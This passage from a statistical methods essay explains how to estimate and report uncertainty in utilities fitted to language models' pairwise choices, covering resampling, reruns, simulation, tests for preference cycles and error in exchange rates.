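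It can't test the sizes of the gaps either. For example, Qwen3.6 Plus has fitted utilities of −2.49 for saving one cockroach, −2.13 for two and −1.94 for 60. The order is right, but the step from two to 60 is about half as large as the step from one to two, and on a logarithmic curve it would be almost five times as large. The utilities may be wrong, since these outcomes are at the bottom of the scale, where errors tend to be largest, or the model may not value cockroaches logarithmically.

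The study collected its answers at temperature 0, so they determine the order of the outcomes much better than the distances between them. That is adequate for the main experiment, which compares outcomes from the upper and lower thirds of each ranking. The fitted gaps in those comparisons had a median of 2.32, although the smallest was only 0.31.

### Standard errors for particular gaps

A claim about how two outcomes compare needs a standard error for the difference between their utilities. Separate error bars for each utility aren't enough, because the two estimates can share much of their error. In the earlier example, where the compared pairs formed a band of near neighbours, the standard error of the difference was 0.2 for neighbours and 1.2 for outcomes 400 places apart.

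The table shows the results five methods would give for a study with 36 random opponents per outcome, 20 responses per pair and an average information of 0.2 per response. As in the earlier examples, pair-specific deviations with $\tau = 0.5$ make the true standard error 0.17.

| Method | Reported standard error | Main errors it misses |
|---|---:|---|
| Formula based on the graph's resistance | 0.12 | Pair-specific deviations, bias |
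| Resampling responses within each pair | 0.12 | Pair-specific deviations |
| Simulating answers from known utilities | 0.12 | Any departure from the choice model |
| Resampling whole pairs | 0.17 | Deviations that many pairs share |
| Rerunning the study with new pairs | 0.17 | Errors common to both runs |

The formula takes the least work and shows which groups of outcomes are poorly linked. A researcher can partly correct its standard errors using the residuals of the fit. In this example, the squared differences between observed and predicted wins are 1.95 times as large as expected from sampling noise, so the researcher multiplies the standard error by the square root of 1.95, which raises it from 0.12 to 0.17. The corrected standard error is still only approximate after active selection, because the usual theory assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the utilities, as Fang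 and colleagues note.

To resample pairs, the researcher draws pairs with replacement, as many as the study queried, and keeps all 20 responses to each pair together. The researcher refits the utilities to each of several hundred such draws, then takes the standard deviation of each utility gap across the fits. Resampling only the responses keeps the same pairs every time, so each pair's peculiarities stay fixed across the fits.

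An outcome compared with five others has none of those comparisons in about 0.7% of draws, which leaves its utility undetermined. Giving every pair a random positive weight with mean 1 avoids this because no pair drops out. If the researcher suspects that all comparisons between money and lives share a deviation, each draw should keep or drop those comparisons as a block. With only a few blocks, this gives a rough estimate at best.

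Resampling outcomes instead of pairs estimates how much a model's average decisiveness would change with a different list of outcomes. It is less suited to the utility gap between two particular outcomes, because most resamples omit at least one of them.

### A second run and a simulated one

A researcher can refit the same answers from new starting values without querying the model again. The gaps between utilities should agree across fits to several decimal places. If they don't, the program stopped too early or the answers don't determine the utilities.

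A full rerun uses a new random seed, a new starting graph and new answers, so active selection chooses a different sequence of pairs. Comparing the two runs shows how much the utilities depend on luck in the early rounds, which resampling the final data can't show. The standard error of one run is the typical difference between the two runs' utility gaps, divided by $\sqrt2$. To save money, the researcher can split the budget into two independent halves and pool them for the final fit. The standard error of the pooled fit is roughly half the typical difference between the halves.

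Comparing the gaps between utilities across runs is a better check than comparing rankings. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* required a mean rank correlation above 0.80 across five independent runs. If utilities are spread evenly over 10 units, two runs can correlate at 0.80 even when each gap has a standard error of about 2 units. An error that large may be acceptable for a rough ranking of films, but it would make exchange rates meaningless.

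Two runs with the same selection rule share its biases. If both mostly query pairs of options with similar utilities, and the model sometimes picks at random, both fits will have the same distorted scale. Using random pairs for the second run would reveal the distortion.

In a simulation, the researcher knows the right answer. The steps are:

1. Take the fitted utilities as the truth.
2. Generate 20 artificial answers for every pair in the real comparison graph.
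3. Refit the utilities with the same software and penalty.
4. Compare the new gaps with those from step 1, and repeat a few hundred times.

The average error shows how far the method stretches or shrinks the scale, and whether it can recover separate variances. The simulation often reveals programming mistakes too. But the artificial answers follow the choice model exactly, so the researcher should repeat the simulation with pair-specific deviations added. The program also has to choose the pairs again in each simulation to include the effects of active selection.

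Simulated coin tosses give a baseline for other statistics. Mazeika and colleagues report an average confidence of 58.7% for random answers, where confidence is the share of responses choosing the more popular option. This almost exactly matches the 58.8% expected from 20 tosses. With two tosses the expected average is 75%, so a model with no preference can appear to have a strong one if a study repeats each question only a few times.

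### Tests for circular preferences

Directly detecting a preference cycle among three outcomes requires answers to all three pairs. If a study queries 7.2% of the pairs at random, the chance that it includes all three is $0.072^3$, or about 0.04%. For 500 outcomes, that gives about 7,700 complete sets out of 20.7 million. If each outcome is compared with $d$ others on average (the average degree), the number of complete sets is roughly $d^3/6$ regardless of the number of outcomes, so a study with average degree 10 has fewer than 200.

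Seven thousand random sets of three outcomes would be enough to estimate how common cycles are. Active selection supplies roughly 40,000 sets in the running example, but nearly all contain outcomes with similar utilities. If choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, single answers to the three pairs form a cycle about 4% of the time for random sets and about 23% for sets whose utilities span up to 0.8 units, so the choice of pairs alone would make the same model look about six times as inconsistent.

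Filling in the missing answers with predictions creates the opposite error. It makes the model look more consistent than it is, because a fit with one mean per outcome never predicts a cycle of majority choices. Autenrieth's study had neither problem because it covered every pair, so all 487,344 sets of three outcomes were available. A sparse study can include a pilot that compares every pair among 60 random outcomes, which provides 34,220 sets.

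Checking sets of three is also a less complete test when pairs are missing. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains that when every pair has been compared, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, which the statisticians Kendall and Smith called a circular triad. In a sparse graph, the model may prefer a mug to a kayak, the kayak to a horse, the horse to $10 and the $10 to the mug, without having been asked about the other two pairs. Checking sets of three would miss this cycle of four, because each set includes a pair that wasn't compared.

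A better test for sparse data, from Singh and Davidov's *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), adds up the squared differences between the observed and fitted gaps, weighted by the number of responses. If the choices fit on one scale, the gaps around any closed loop of queried pairs add up to zero, apart from noise. The number of independent loops is the number of pairs minus $N-1$. Singh and Davidov prove that their test can't detect any lack of fit when the pairs connect the outcomes without forming a loop.

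Singh and Davidov describe detection in terms of inconsistent sets of three, but a loop of four can also leave residuals that no utilities remove. The 8,965 pairs in *Utility Engineering* provide 8,466 independent loops. With 20 responses per pair, a rough calculation suggests that this is enough to detect pair-specific deviations with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Almost any real model would fail a test this sensitive, so a study should report the estimated size of the deviations as well as the test result. Singh and Davidov develop the theory for numerical responses and treat binary choices as an extension, so a language model study should calibrate the test by simulation.

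The simulation has to use the study's own graph. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) shows that when some comparisons are missing, a standard index of inconsistency depends on how many sets of three items have two or three of their pairs compared. Two studies with different graphs can therefore get different values even if their answers are equally inconsistent.

### How errors reach the trade-off ratios

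Suppose a researcher fits logarithmic curves to the utilities of saving 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives in each of two countries. The curves have the same slope and imply a ratio of ten to one between lives in the two countries. If the gap between two outcomes' utilities has a standard error of 0.17, each utility has a standard error of about 0.12. The height of each curve is an average over four quantities, which halves its standard error to 0.06, so the difference in height between the curves has a standard error of 0.085.

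The logarithm of the ratio is the difference in height divided by the slope. With a slope of 0.5, the logarithm's standard error is 0.17 from the heights and 0.08 from the slope, or 0.19 combined, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 7 to 14. With a slope of 0.1 and equally precise utilities, the combined error is 0.93 and the interval runs from about 1.6 to 62.

Ratios are also skewed. In the second case, the median of the possible ratios is 10 but the mean is about 15, and a slope near zero would make some of them extremely large. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) handles this by computing exchange rates separately for each draw from the distribution of plausible preference weights and reporting the median. With resampled pairs, the researcher can do the same by refitting the utilities and curves and recalculating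 the ratio for each resample. The median and the middle 95% of the results then account for the errors in both heights and slopes, but not for the error from assuming a logarithmic curve.

The ratios in a chart can also share an error. Mazeika and colleagues express each set of exchange rates relative to one pivot good, which is Japan in their chart of lives from different countries. If Japan's curve is 0.06 too high, every other country's rate is off by the same factor. That factor is 1.1 at a slope of 0.5 and 1.8 at a slope of 0.1. The order of the other countries stays the same, but the chart understates how much the model values lives in each of them relative to lives in Japan.

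### What a study should publish

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per queried pair. Each row should give the two outcomes, the round in which the program selected them, each outcome's wins in each presentation order, and the number of unusable replies. For *Utility Engineering* this would be 8,965 rows per model. Other researchers could then repeat every check that needs no new queries, and try other choice models and penalties. The number of unusable replies matters because studies treat them differently. Zhou and Ackerman count each one as half a vote for each outcome, which pulls the fitted utility gap towards zero.

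The held-out pairs belong in a separate file, with a note on when and how the researcher drew them. The paper itself should include:

- the number of different pairs and the number of responses, stated separately
- the selection rule with its settings and random seeds
- the smallest and average degree, and whether the graph is connected and the answers satisfy Ford's condition
- the choice model, the penalty, any pseudolabels and the rule for stopping the fit
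- the exact model version, prompt and temperature
- held-out accuracy and average predicted and observed shares, by size of gap
- the estimated size of the pair-specific deviations
- an interval for every gap or ratio that a conclusion depends on.

The study should also publish the utilities from each resampled fit so that readers can compute intervals for other gaps. A thousand fits of 500 outcomes produce half a million numbers, which take up a few megabytes.
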